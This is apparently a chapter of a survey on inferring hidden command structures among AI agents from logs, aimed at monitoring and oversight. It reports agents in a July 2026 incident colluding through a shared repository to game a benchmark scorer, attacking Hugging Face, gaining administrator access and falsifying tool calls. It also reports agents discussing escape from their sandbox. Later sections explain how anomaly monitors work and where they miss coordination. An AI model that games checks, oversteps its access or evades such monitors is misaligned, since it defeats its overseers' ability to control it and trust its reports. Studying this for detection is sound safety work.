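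An agent that regularly acts before the others will look like a leader in lagged correlations, even if it is only a first mover. Delaying it should show whether it is in command, since followers wait for a commander but will start without a first mover. Acting early can itself bring influence. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.3 million posts on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The first comment on a post drew the largest share of replies 17.5% of the time, which the paper attributes to the comment's position. Whether 17.5% is more than chance depends on how many comments the threads had, and the median thread had only two commenters.

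The first mover may even be the follower quickest to obey. Garland and colleagues warn that when the lowest-ranking animals are the first to respond to a call that tracking devices don't record, they will appear to be leading.

A scheduler shows nearly every sign of command because its job is to assign work, so it is more useful to identify who writes the schedule. Moltbook agents mostly run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at regular intervals to work through a checklist. Moltbook told agents to fetch a checklist from its server and follow it. Using 41 archived snapshots of the site's instructions, Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes over 40 days and compared them with the agents' activity. Daily posts halved after Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March. Agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist.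 In a log, thousands of agents would change their behavior together, but their instructions would have come from whoever edited the checklist rather than from another agent.

Command is hardest to identify when the agent is a gatekeeper, meaning it controls a resource that others need. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than those without it. Other agents may wait for a gatekeeper and accept its terms because they have no alternative. To test this, the monitor can offer them a second source of supplies and see whether they still comply. It should also look for requests unrelated to the resource. If the agent that hands out supplies starts to demand help with its own reports and the others comply, it is using its control of supplies to command them.

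### Measuring hierarchy in a graph

Researchers have devised several measures of how hierarchical a network is. They help summarise a large graph, but their interpretation depends entirely on what the graph's arrows represent.

In 1994 the organisational researcher David Krackhardt described an ideal hierarchy with four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1:

- **Connectedness:** everyone belongs to a single network.
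- **Hierarchy:** no two people can each reach the other by following arrows.
- **Efficiency:** there are no more links than the network needs to hold together.
- **Least upper bound:** every pair has a closest common superior, which prevents conflicting lines of command.

A tree with one agent at the top scores 1 on all four measures. If an agent in that tree gets a second boss, efficiency falls slightly.

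Gupte and colleagues took a different approach in 2011 with a measure called agony. An algorithm gives every agent a rank, with 1 at the top, and penalises arrows that fail to point downwards. As Tatti (2019), in *Faster way to agony*, explains, the penalty grows with the severity of the violation. For an arrow from *u* to *v*, it is

max(0, rank of *u* − rank of *v* + 1).

The graph's agony is the lowest total penalty that any ranking can achieve. If A directs B, B directs D, D directs H, and H starts directing A, the ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 put a penalty of 4 on the arrow from H to A. No other ranking has a lower total, so the graph's agony is 4.

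Minimising agony gives each agent a rank, so a monitor can compare the ranks with the declared organisation and look for agents that rank higher than they should. However, this comparison may miss a small hidden hierarchy in a large population. Letizia, Barucca and Lillo (2016), in *Resolution of ranking hierarchies in directed networks*, found that the method can fail when the hierarchy is weak and its levels are small compared with the whole network. Repeating the procedure within the groups it finds partly solves the problem.

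Global reaching centrality measures how far one agent's reach exceeds everyone else's. Mones, Vicsek and Vicsek (2012), in *Hierarchy measure for complex networks*, first calculate each agent's local reaching centrality, *C(i)*, the share of the other agents that it can reach by following arrows. With *N* agents and a highest local score of *C*max, the global score is

GRC = Σ [*C*max − *C(i)*] / (*N* − 1).

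In an example tree of eight agents, A directs B and C, B directs D and E, C directs F and G, and D directs H.

| Agent | Others it can reach | *C(i)* | *C*max − *C(i)* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7/7 | 0 |
| B | 3 (D, E, H) | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| C | 2 (F, G) | 2/7 | 5/7 |
| D | 1 (H) | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| E, F, G, H | 0 | 0 | 1 each |

The last column adds up to 43/7. Dividing by 7 gives 43/49, or about 0.88.

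Now suppose A has no authority and only publishes facts that the other seven read. A reaches everyone and nobody else reaches anyone, so the score is 1. A news feed therefore scores as more hierarchical than an actual chain of command. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) points out that only a star-shaped network like this one can get a perfect score. The table shows that the other measures don't distinguish command from publishing either.

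| Graph of eight agents | Krackhardt's hierarchy dimension | Agony | GRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tree above | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| A publishes facts to seven readers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Single file, each agent directing the next | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| The tree, with every agent also reporting to its boss | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The last row is the most difficult for a monitor. If the graph has an arrow for every message, ordinary progress reports make every agent reachable from every other, and none of the three measures detects the hierarchy. The monitor has to use the marks of command to separate assignments from reports before it draws the graph.

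A shuffled baseline guards against some false alarms. Mones and colleagues randomise a network by repeatedly picking two arrows and swapping their endpoints, which preserves each agent's number of incoming and outgoing arrows. These swaps leave the star unchanged, so its shuffled score is also 1, and A's many outgoing arrows are enough to explain the result. The paper *Emergent hierarchy through conductance-based node constraints* (2021) describes another remedy, a 2015 measure based on random walks that gives stars and single files lower scores because they are not noticeably hierarchical. Neither method can identify what passes along the arrows, so the scores would be the same whether A was spreading facts or orders through a given tree.

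### Recovering Enron's hierarchy from email

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, a federal regulator released hundreds of thousands of its employees' emails, which let researchers compare communication patterns with a real organisation chart. In *Automated Social Hierarchy Detection through Email Network Analysis*, Rowe, Creamer and colleagues (2007) tried to recover the hierarchy of Enron's western power-trading division without reading the messages. The data included 54 email users from that division.

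The method combines 11 features. Some describe the flow of messages, including how many emails a person exchanged and how quickly others replied, on the assumption that people reply faster to someone important. Others describe the person's position in the network, such as betweenness, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Several depend on cliques, groups in which everybody has exchanged emails with everybody else. A clique of *n* people adds 2ⁿ⁻¹ points to each member's raw clique score, so large cliques count for far more than small ones. The person's social score is a weighted average of all the features, each rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

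The division's head, vice-president Tim Belden, came first with 75.7. His two administrative assistants came second and third, with 63.5 and 62.8, and a junior staff member was fourth. The other two vice-presidents in the ranking came 17th and 24th. One director was 38th, just below the receptionist.

Rowe and colleagues' ranking of 47 people places Belden accurately, but it separates the eight vice-presidents and directors from the other 39 with an AUROC of only 0.69. Counting emails alone would give 0.61. With only eight senior people, that is a small improvement for ten extra features. The paper's description of the top of the hierarchy as recovered with great accuracy therefore fits Belden better than it fits the senior group as a whole.

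The assistants scored high because they were brokers. Their betweenness was 278 and 261, compared with 370 for Belden and 15 for the vice-president in 17th place. The method identified people who connected the division, and some of them had little formal authority. An AI agent that routes messages for a team would probably rank near the top for the same reason.

Rowe and colleagues suggest that the differences from the official chart reveal the division's true social hierarchy. They may be partly right, since assistants can have considerable informal power. But if agreement with the chart counts as success and any differences are treated as insight, comparing the results with the chart can't show that the method is wrong.

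The weights are also hard to choose. Users can adjust them when the result doesn't match the organisation they expect, but a monitor looking for a hidden organisation has no known structure to compare the result with. In *Discovering Organizational Hierarchy through a Corporate Ranking Algorithm*, Creamer, Stolfo and colleagues later set the weights with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of features along which people differ most. This removes the need for manual tuning, but that combination may still reflect how connected people are rather than their rank. Response times are likely to be less informative for AI agents, whose speed depends more on their model and workload than on who wrote to them.

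### Inferring human direction on Moltbook

The commander may also be a person. Soon after Moltbook opened in January 2026, its agents appeared to found a religion, discuss their own consciousness and declare humanity obsolete. Security researchers then found that the site's database was unprotected, and anyone with access to the exposed system could post as any agent. The site's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts.

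*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to infer from the timing of posts which agents people were directing. An agent that follows its scheduled heartbeat should post at regular intervals, and a person who tells it to post immediately will disrupt that rhythm. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their average. Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced. The data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days, but only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had the five posts needed for a score.

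Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between. Li concluded that people drove most of the viral episodes and that none of the six came from a clearly autonomous agent.

The weak point is the assumption that irregular timing means human involvement. Li acknowledges other possible causes, including differences in how owners configure their agents and technical problems with the computers that run them. Calculations for four hypothetical agents that never receive a prompt from a person show how much these causes can matter.

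| Fully automatic agent | CoV | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at every four-hourly heartbeat | 0 | Autonomous |
| Posts at a random quarter of its four-hourly heartbeats | 0.87 | In between |
| Posts every four hours for three days on either side of a 68-hour outage | 1.8 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every half hour on a laptop that is off from 17:00 to 09:00 | 2.6 | Human-influenced |

An agent that decides at random whether to post at each heartbeat, with probability *p*, has a CoV of √(1 − *p*). It would count as autonomous only if it posted at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats, even though deciding whether to post is what the software's instructions require.

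The third row refers to a real outage, which took Moltbook offline from 31 January to 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Li discards intervals shorter than a second but describes no correction for the outage, so the shutdown may have made some agents that posted regularly look human.

Data from Zerhoudi and colleagues also count against the assumption. They calculated the CoV of the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their study. Ninety-nine were irregular, with a CoV of at least 0.7, but their median intervals were under four minutes, and one agent performed 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds. The researchers took this as clear evidence of automation. Their calculation included comments, which Li excluded, so the two results don't directly conflict, but the data do show that software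 can be very irregular.

Li had no agents whose level of human involvement was known, so the main validation came from the shutdown, when Moltbook reset every agent's login. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that agents under human direction returned first. But Li also reports that the share of autonomous agents rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and explains that they came back before the human operators did. The two explanations are hard to reconcile. If every agent needed a person to log it in again, the order of return mostly reflects how closely owners were paying attention.

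Independent signals didn't support the classification either. In the abstract of the first version, Li reported that timing agreed with evidence from content and ownership. The revised version, with more data, found no significant association between timing and either of the other signals. Li now argues that the three signals capture different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, but the same result would be likely if timing were a poor measure of human involvement.

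The finding about viral episodes is weaker than it sounds. Timing was enough to classify only four of the six originators, three as irregular and one as in between. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, a random sample of four would include no autonomous agents 51% of the time.

Regular timing doesn't rule out human direction either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) emphasises that people write the configuration files that shape what Moltbook agents discuss and how. An owner who instructs an agent to promote a cryptocurrency every four hours has complete control over it, but a test based on timing will still classify the agent as autonomous. Very fast posting is also limited as evidence. *Autoreflection* (2026) identifies one agent that posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. That speed is good evidence that software submitted the text, but not that the software chose the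 topic.

Timing gave better evidence when Li compared it across accounts. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all on 5 February. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes this to a single operator running a script. The gap would be hard to explain as four people typing, but it doesn't quite prove a single operator, because separate programs watching the same feed of new posts would also comment within seconds of each other. The accounts' comments were also more varied than usual, which Li acknowledges could point to several operators or to deliberately varied prompts.

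A person can also influence an agent without directing it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, compared the posts of 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter activity and found that agents resembled their owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users in topics, values, emotion and style. The resemblance remained among agents whose owners had written no public description for them. The researchers think agents probably absorb these traits from everyday conversations and files, so an agent's posts may reflect its owner's views even if the owner never told it what to post.

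## The chain of assignments in the July 2026 OpenAI incident

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, and agents given those tasks began to look for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another in a software repository they all used.

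By 13 July, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the resulting message board had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened.

The declared organisation had no links between agents, so the investigators had no legitimate reporting lines to exclude. They still had to work out which of more than 70,000 messages and files were assignments, who sent them, and whether anyone followed them.

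### A founder, a successor and recruiters

Late on 8 July, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task posted the board's first message, asking for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research.

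The successor decided to delegate work and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. METR estimates that it sent about 20% of all assignments at its peak on 9 July, about 5% by 11 July, and about 10% across all its active periods. These figures are uncertain because they compare counts from two different ways of recognising an assignment.

Agents that accepted the successor's assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received an assignment downstream of the successor. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

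One project shows how the chain worked. On 9 July, an agent called 49903 proposed an experiment that might reveal how the scorer worked but could also spoil the task of any agent that ran it. Several agents tried it, then interest faded. The successor revived the project, put a series of agents in charge of it, and told them to recruit volunteers whose budgets were running out. On 11 July, one recruit ran the experiment with technical help from at least half a dozen others, and agents on the board learned part of what the successor wanted to know.

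The attack on Hugging Face had different leaders. Agents called JAN183411 and LILY divided it into parts and assigned other agents to them, while the successor sent only some of the assignments. Most of the attackers probably didn't need an order. METR analysed 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. The share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a breakthrough.

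The attack therefore seems to have spread mainly because agents that already had the same goal heard about it. About 95% of them ran on the same internal research model, and they had similar tasks, so common causes explain much of their enthusiasm. A monitor that interpreted the surge as obedience to a leader would have been mostly wrong.

### Holds and vetoes

The agents also developed rules for sharing files and infrastructure. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan.

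In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and acted only when no veto came. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

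Other agents disregarded the rules. One allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a risky plan. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite its hold, and a third noted that many agents were violating a hold that it still respected.

These rules are evidence of organisation, but only limited evidence of command. Any agent could issue a veto, so obeying a veto did not mean accepting another agent as a superior.

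### Did the successor command anyone?

The strongest evidence of command is that agents passed on the successor's assignments, often to agents that had no direct contact with the successor. The recruits' experiments also produced information for the whole board, some of which the successor had specifically requested. Agents that are only spreading news don't normally put successive agents in charge of a project or tell them whom to recruit.

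The most striking evidence, though harder to interpret, is that some agents agreed to experiments that could crash them or ruin their tasks. Agent 53927 agreed to a test that might crash it permanently, said it would report back, and never did. Another agent was told to go ahead with an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", and it did. A third, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to postpone it. After a recruiter pressed it to keep its promise, KAM1196A decided to run the experiment, but METR could not confirm that it did.

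Several of these agents believed they had little to lose by giving up their task. They had seen a flag obtained by a shortcut and thought a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could still have passed. A monitor that could see only the outcomes would therefore overestimate how obedient they were, because it would miss that they expected to be disqualified anyway.

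This explanation fits one recruit less well. It also thought it was disqualified, but it still had a very large budget, worried about forfeiting its chance, and agreed only after other agents told it to sacrifice its run. Agent 49903, which had proposed the scorer experiment, decided that its own version was too risky and removed it minutes before submitting its task, so the board evidently couldn't make every agent take the risk.

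There is some evidence that it mattered to the agents who gave an order. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, a coordinator called CDA23 announced that future go-aheads would need a cryptographic signature. Nineteen agents published keys and signed 429 messages by the end of the day. But signed messages made up under 1% of the board's messages that week, and at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

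The best test would be to replay the same request under a different name. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they might have accepted reasonable requests from anyone.

The handover from founder to successor is weak evidence that a role survived a change of holder, because the founder was still running later that day and the successor built most of the role itself. Later coordinators emerged around new projects and did not inherit the successor's position.

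The evidence supports calling the successor's projects a chain of command. The successor assigned work over several days, and other agents took risks to carry it out and recruited more agents to help. The board as a whole was looser, with several coordinators, many volunteers and rules that agents often ignored.

### Rebuilding the chain

METR had two main records. One was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The other was a set of about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. Reconstructing the incident required connecting the two.

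To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators had AI agents search for the action that wrote each of 100 randomly sampled messages. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it identified only a likely agent, often because part of that agent's transcript was missing, and it found no writer for the last one. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, though a sample of 100 can't exclude a figure slightly below 95%. The transcripts themselves contained a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

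The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR looked for moments when an agent saw the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between from the number of steps. If an agent saw 10:00 and then 10:20 with 40 equal steps between them, the tenth step would be at 10:05. The estimate is poor if one of those steps was a long wait.

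The investigators tested the method by hiding each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly measures accuracy where the method has the most information. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. METR had estimated ten of these times, with errors of no more than a few minutes.

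With a timing error of 12 seconds, an investigator can follow an assignment that takes an hour but can't always identify the message that prompted an action. In the board's first three hours, agents posted a message about every nine seconds, so the error could change which message seems to have arrived just before an agent changed course.

To find out who had acted on which message, METR had a language model go through the transcripts in long stretches. From each stretch, the model picked the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read, labelled them as assignments, questions and so on, and summarised them. METR then matched the messages agents wrote with those other agents read. Linking each assignment to the agents that read it, and then to the assignments those agents wrote, gives a tree.

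The method counted a message as read only if an agent did something non-trivial with it, so an assignment that everyone ignored would have a writer but no reader. Because of this bias, the resulting tree can show that orders travelled through several agents, but not how often agents obeyed them.

### Missing and falsified records

METR's first sets of transcripts, about 285 in total, came from searches for signs of the intrusion and later turned out to contain only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. Gaps this large are very damaging to a tree of assignments, because a full chain is visible only if every agent in it left a record. Suppose each agent's part of a chain has a 30% chance of being in the data, independently of the others. A chain of three assignments connects four agents, so a monitor would see the whole chain 0.8% of the time, compared with 66% if coverage were 90%.

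The investigators also misread the early data. They took "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a phase of some large project, and learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit, when they had the fuller set of transcripts. The name usually referred to the successor, the board's most important organiser.

Some records contain falsified tool calls. According to their own reasoning, the agents that falsified them aimed to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. METR found only small-scale cases, in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%). The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some known cases, including one by the founder, and more skilful falsification might leave no visible trace.

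Keeping two records in different places helps limit the damage when an agent alters its own transcript. The message board doesn't automatically change too, so a monitor can look for messages on the board with no matching action in the transcripts, or for posts recorded in the transcripts that never appeared on the board. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages on the board but saw none succeed. It could not rule out later changes, because agents had gained administrator access by 19 July and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July.

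Innocent faults can look like tampering. When an agent's working environment crashed and restarted, the agent lost its recent memory, and the same period was missing from its transcript. One agent found messages on the board under its own name that it didn't remember sending. METR also found a falsified tool call that appeared to predate the board, and thinks the likely explanation is a misordered transcript, a bad time estimate or a false alarm.

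The investigators relied on AI agents for most of the analysis because there was so much data. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart, invented differences between two datasets, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR warns that they may have exaggerated how coordinated the agents in the incident were. Its staff could check only samples by hand, so the quoted messages are better evidence for a chain of command than the percentages.

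### Would behaviour alone have been enough?

The investigators relied on both the messages and the agents' private reasoning to work out who was assigning what to whom. The case therefore does not show that a monitor could have found the same structure from behaviour alone. Even identifying senders and recipients depended partly on the text, because agents wrote their own names into their messages and the board did not check them. A monitor that couldn't read the text would have needed the repository's access logs to see which agent wrote each entry and which agents opened it.

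With such logs, several signals might have been visible.

| Signal | Where it might have appeared | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents open entries that other agents wrote | Throughout, from 8 July | Ordinary use of shared software |
| Readers start new work, then write entries for others | After the successor's assignments | Useful news |
| Agents stop running soon after opening an entry | Among the recruits | Budgets running out |
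| Most agents switch to the same target | On 11 July, in the attack | A discovery that helps everyone |

The first signal would have been the most useful for raising an alarm, because isolated agents had no reason to exchange anything. On 4 July, before the main board existed, agents had already used the repository so heavily that it failed, and OpenAI opened a security investigation. The company switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, but agents were leaving each other messages again two days later.

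The second signal comes closest to detecting command. A monitor could measure how often other agents start something new shortly after opening a given agent's entries, then compare that rate with the rate in copies of the log where that agent's entries are shifted in time. The successor should stand out if its assignments changed what others did. The agent that announced the breakthrough on 11 July should also stand out, although it was not assigning work. To tell the two apart, the monitor would have to check whether agents sent results back to the agent whose entries they had opened.

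On 9 July, an agent warned others to abandon a dangerous experiment after the agents that had volunteered for it fell silent. Using only the times at which agents stopped running, METR found that seven had stopped in the five minutes before the warning, while no other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stops. This suggests that the experiment disabled several agents together. The comparison doesn't identify who asked them to take part, because the warning was a reaction to their silence.

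An accident on 12 July came close to the removal experiment that would test for a leader. At about 01:30, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that morning. The attack then slowed. But many ordinary participants disappeared too, and those who remained had found little of use, so the slowdown can't show that the attack depended on the coordinators.

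Without the agents' reasoning, a monitor would also have inferred some influence between agents where there was none. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board and announced it. About five hours later, another agent did the same, and the practice eventually spread. METR concluded that the two had probably invented mailboxes independently. The second agent's reasoning shows that it thought of the idea while dealing with an overcrowded board and believed it was new. The order of events alone would have suggested that it copied the first agent.

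### A public record from a German wiki

Outside researchers can't easily test behavioural methods on the July data, because OpenAI holds the transcripts. They can instead use data from a second incident, which Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published on 4 September 2026 with *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how agents working on timed research questions spent weeks leaving each other answers on a dormant German wiki, while a volunteer moderator deleted their pages.

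Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 posts under 3,700 self-given names. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) notes that the second figure is a count of names, not of authenticated participants. The public data contains the text, username and time of 14,591 saved edits to 4,579 pages.

A researcher could hide the text, try to infer the agents' relationships from the names, pages and times, and then check the answers against the text. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) shows how easily this can go wrong. Murtuza took pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours, counted the pairs made by different agents, and ran a permutation test that shuffled the names.

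The first attempt gave a p-value of 0.0005, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can give, because of how the program selected pairs, so it is not evidence of coordination. The program had already discarded every pair in which both edits were by the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were therefore by different agents, and no shuffle could produce a higher count.

The corrected test gave the opposite result. The two edits came from different agents in 88.55% of the 27,162 pairs, a significantly lower share than in the shuffled data, so agents seemed to be returning to their own pages more than responding to others. Yet when Murtuza searched the text, he found signs of messages between agents in 4,320 edits (31.6%).

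The way names were shuffled probably explains much of this contradiction. Most agents were active on the wiki for only an hour or two, so their edits fell close together. Shuffling names across the whole record scatters each agent's edits over weeks, which makes pairs of edits by the same agent artificially rare. A fairer test would swap names only among agents active at the same time and treat an agent's consecutive edits to a page as one event.

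Missing links between records caused further errors. Murtuza's program at first matched none of 5,217 page deletions to the agents' edits, because the page names differed between two files. After this was fixed, the program matched 3,969 of them. The first text search also missed communication, because it looked for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply" while the agents had been using words like "relay" and "cohort". It found only 33 edits that contained communication.

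The wiki may not contain a chain of command. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) found in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* that simple copying can reproduce most of the group's structure. Agents chose pages roughly in proportion to how often those pages appeared in the list of recent edits, so a page with a fifth of the last 100 entries attracted about a fifth of the choices. In a simulation with no leaders or goals, only this rule and a fixed rate of new pages, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 names, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki.

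A busy page is therefore weak evidence that its author was in charge. Copying could also explain how conventions spread on the July message board, but not why the successor sent particular jobs to particular agents. For those assignments, it helps to know how often a leader emerges when agents are allowed to talk. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) gave teams of agents an official forum and reports that one agent took the lead only in rare runs. The comparison is rough because those teams were far smaller than the July group and used different models.

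The wiki data also has gaps that no analysis can fill. De Marzo and colleagues note that it does not record what agents read, that some agents changed their names, and that others shared a name. The data also contains no private reasoning, and Fortune (2026) reports that agents left related messages elsewhere, including on a chemistry teacher's wiki and on text-sharing sites. The data is best suited to testing whether a method can detect who replied to whom. To test whether the method can detect command, OpenAI or an outside investigator could run it on the July access logs with the text removed, then check whether it ranks the successor and the known recruiters above agents that merely posted useful news.

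## Anomaly detection and false alarms

An anomaly is a departure from a baseline, which describes how the agents usually behave or are supposed to behave. OpenAI meant its July agents to work alone, so any exchange between them was an anomaly. Agents in most teams exchange messages all day, so a monitor needs a baseline of their normal communication to detect a change.

Anomalies, undeclared structure and wrongdoing can each occur without the other two. If an operator doubles a team's workload, the team's message counts will be anomalous even though its organisation is the same and no agent has misbehaved. If Coder has asked for Tester's approval since the team's first day, the team has undeclared structure, but the habit may be sensible, and a baseline built from past logs will treat it as normal. An agent that leaks customer data on its own, through its usual tool at its usual hour, does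 wrong without creating an anomaly in the graph or relying on undeclared structure. An anomaly therefore justifies little more than a closer look at some agents.

### Building a baseline

A monitor can build its baseline from the declared organisation or from past logs. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the declared organisation. It draws a graph of every interaction that the agents' roles, tools and permissions allow, then compares the graph with what the agents do. A language model proposes a list of risky paths, and security experts correct it. He and colleagues decided against flagging every path outside the plan because that would cause too many false positives.

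The graph can also miss an attack, as an example from He and colleagues shows. In an automated email assistant, a classifier passes some incoming emails to a responder, which writes and sends replies. A malicious email tricks the responder into sending false information, and the attack follows the same path through the graph as a legitimate reply. SentinelAgent caught it by using language models to read the messages. The paper reports two such case studies but no error rates.

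If the monitor has past logs, it can work without reading message content. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) defines a communication graph as the record of which agent contacts which, when, how often and with how much data. Several features of that graph could change when agents reorganise themselves.

| Feature | Possible sign of hidden organisation | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| New links | Two agents that never interacted begin to | A new project |
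| Centrality | One agent now connects many of the others | Its colleague has left the team |
| Bursts | Several agents act together, then go quiet | A deadline |
| Reciprocity | One-way links start to run both ways | New progress reports |
| Waiting | An agent pauses until another one acts | A slow tool |

The monitor then has to decide how large a change is unusual. Suppose Tester sends Coder four messages a day on average, and one day sends 15. If messages were independent, a day with 15 or more would occur about once in 50,000 days. But one bad bug can produce a dozen messages, so real traffic is much more uneven. It is safer to count how many past days had at least 15 messages. If 3 of the last 100 did, the day is only mildly unusual.

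Slower changes show up in measures of the whole graph. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset about the social network Moltbook, links agents that take part in the same episodes. It tracks how clustered the graph is over time and whether a few agents are becoming more central.

### From log to alert

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step detector that scores a whole run of a multi-agent system at once.

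1. Turn the log into a graph. Each point is one step of the run, with the agent's role, the type of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded. Arrows show time order, delegation, messages and the flow of data.
2. Convert the graph into a list of numbers, *z*, using two neural networks. One network uses the steps' attributes. The other uses the graph's shape, such as how many arrows each step has and how concentrated influence is.
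3. Compare *z* with 150 typical patterns, *c*₁ to *c*₁₅₀, which come from clustering normal runs. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest pattern, minₖ ‖*z* − *cₖ*‖².
4. Raise an alert if the score is above a threshold that fewer than 1% of normal runs should exceed.

Using many patterns matters because normal runs differ. Suppose there are two typical patterns, at (0, 0) and (10, 0). A strange run at (5, 1) scores 26, its squared distance from either pattern. If the detector used only their average, (5, 0), the strange run would score 1 and a typical run at (0, 0) would score 25. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 150 patterns with one, the share of anomalies detected fell from 94.8% to 65.6%.

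The networks learned from 4,494 normal runs and no attacks. For each run, Zhang and colleagues made harmless variants, for example by reordering independent steps, and damaged variants that each broke one rule. In a damaged variant, an agent might act outside its role, a step might take its input from the wrong source, a handover might never finish, or a retry loop might run too long. The networks learned to place each run close to its harmless variants and far from its damaged ones. Some of this damage resembles what a hidden chain of command might do, but the researchers did not test the detector on coalitions or hidden commanders.

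The detector was tested on attacks and ordinary failures. It flagged 5 of 562 normal runs, or 0.89%, though with so few alerts the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.1%. It caught all 311 anomalous runs in two of the test sets and 82.7% of the 497 in the third, ATBench. It took less than a tenth of a second per run on average.

These results are probably too optimistic, because the normal and anomalous runs came from different datasets. The detector may partly have learned to recognise unfamiliar tasks and tools. ATBench also contains 503 safe runs, for which Zhang and colleagues report no results. Running Skynet on them would show how much of its success comes from the change of dataset. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors to separate ATBench's unsafe runs from its safe ones. The best detector had the text of every tool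 call and labelled examples of attacks, yet it caught only 61% of unsafe runs and flagged 21% of safe ones. Skynet has neither the text nor the labelled examples, so it would be surprising if it could do so much better.

It is also uncertain how much the graph's shape contributes to detection. Removing the network that processes it lowered the detection rate from 94.8% to 90.6%. But the complete system detected only 89.4% of the same anomalies in the main experiment, so two runs of the complete system differed by more than the network seemed to add.

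### Detectors that read the messages

Skynet's attributes don't include message text, although a little may have entered through a kind of training variant that paraphrases free-form notes. Most other detectors for language-model systems rely heavily on text. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns each agent's response into a vector that represents its meaning, then combines it with two average vectors, one for the agent's neighbours and one for the whole team. The detector trains only on normal conversations, with random noise added to some agents' vectors to imitate attackers. The less an agent resembles the others, the higher its anomaly score.

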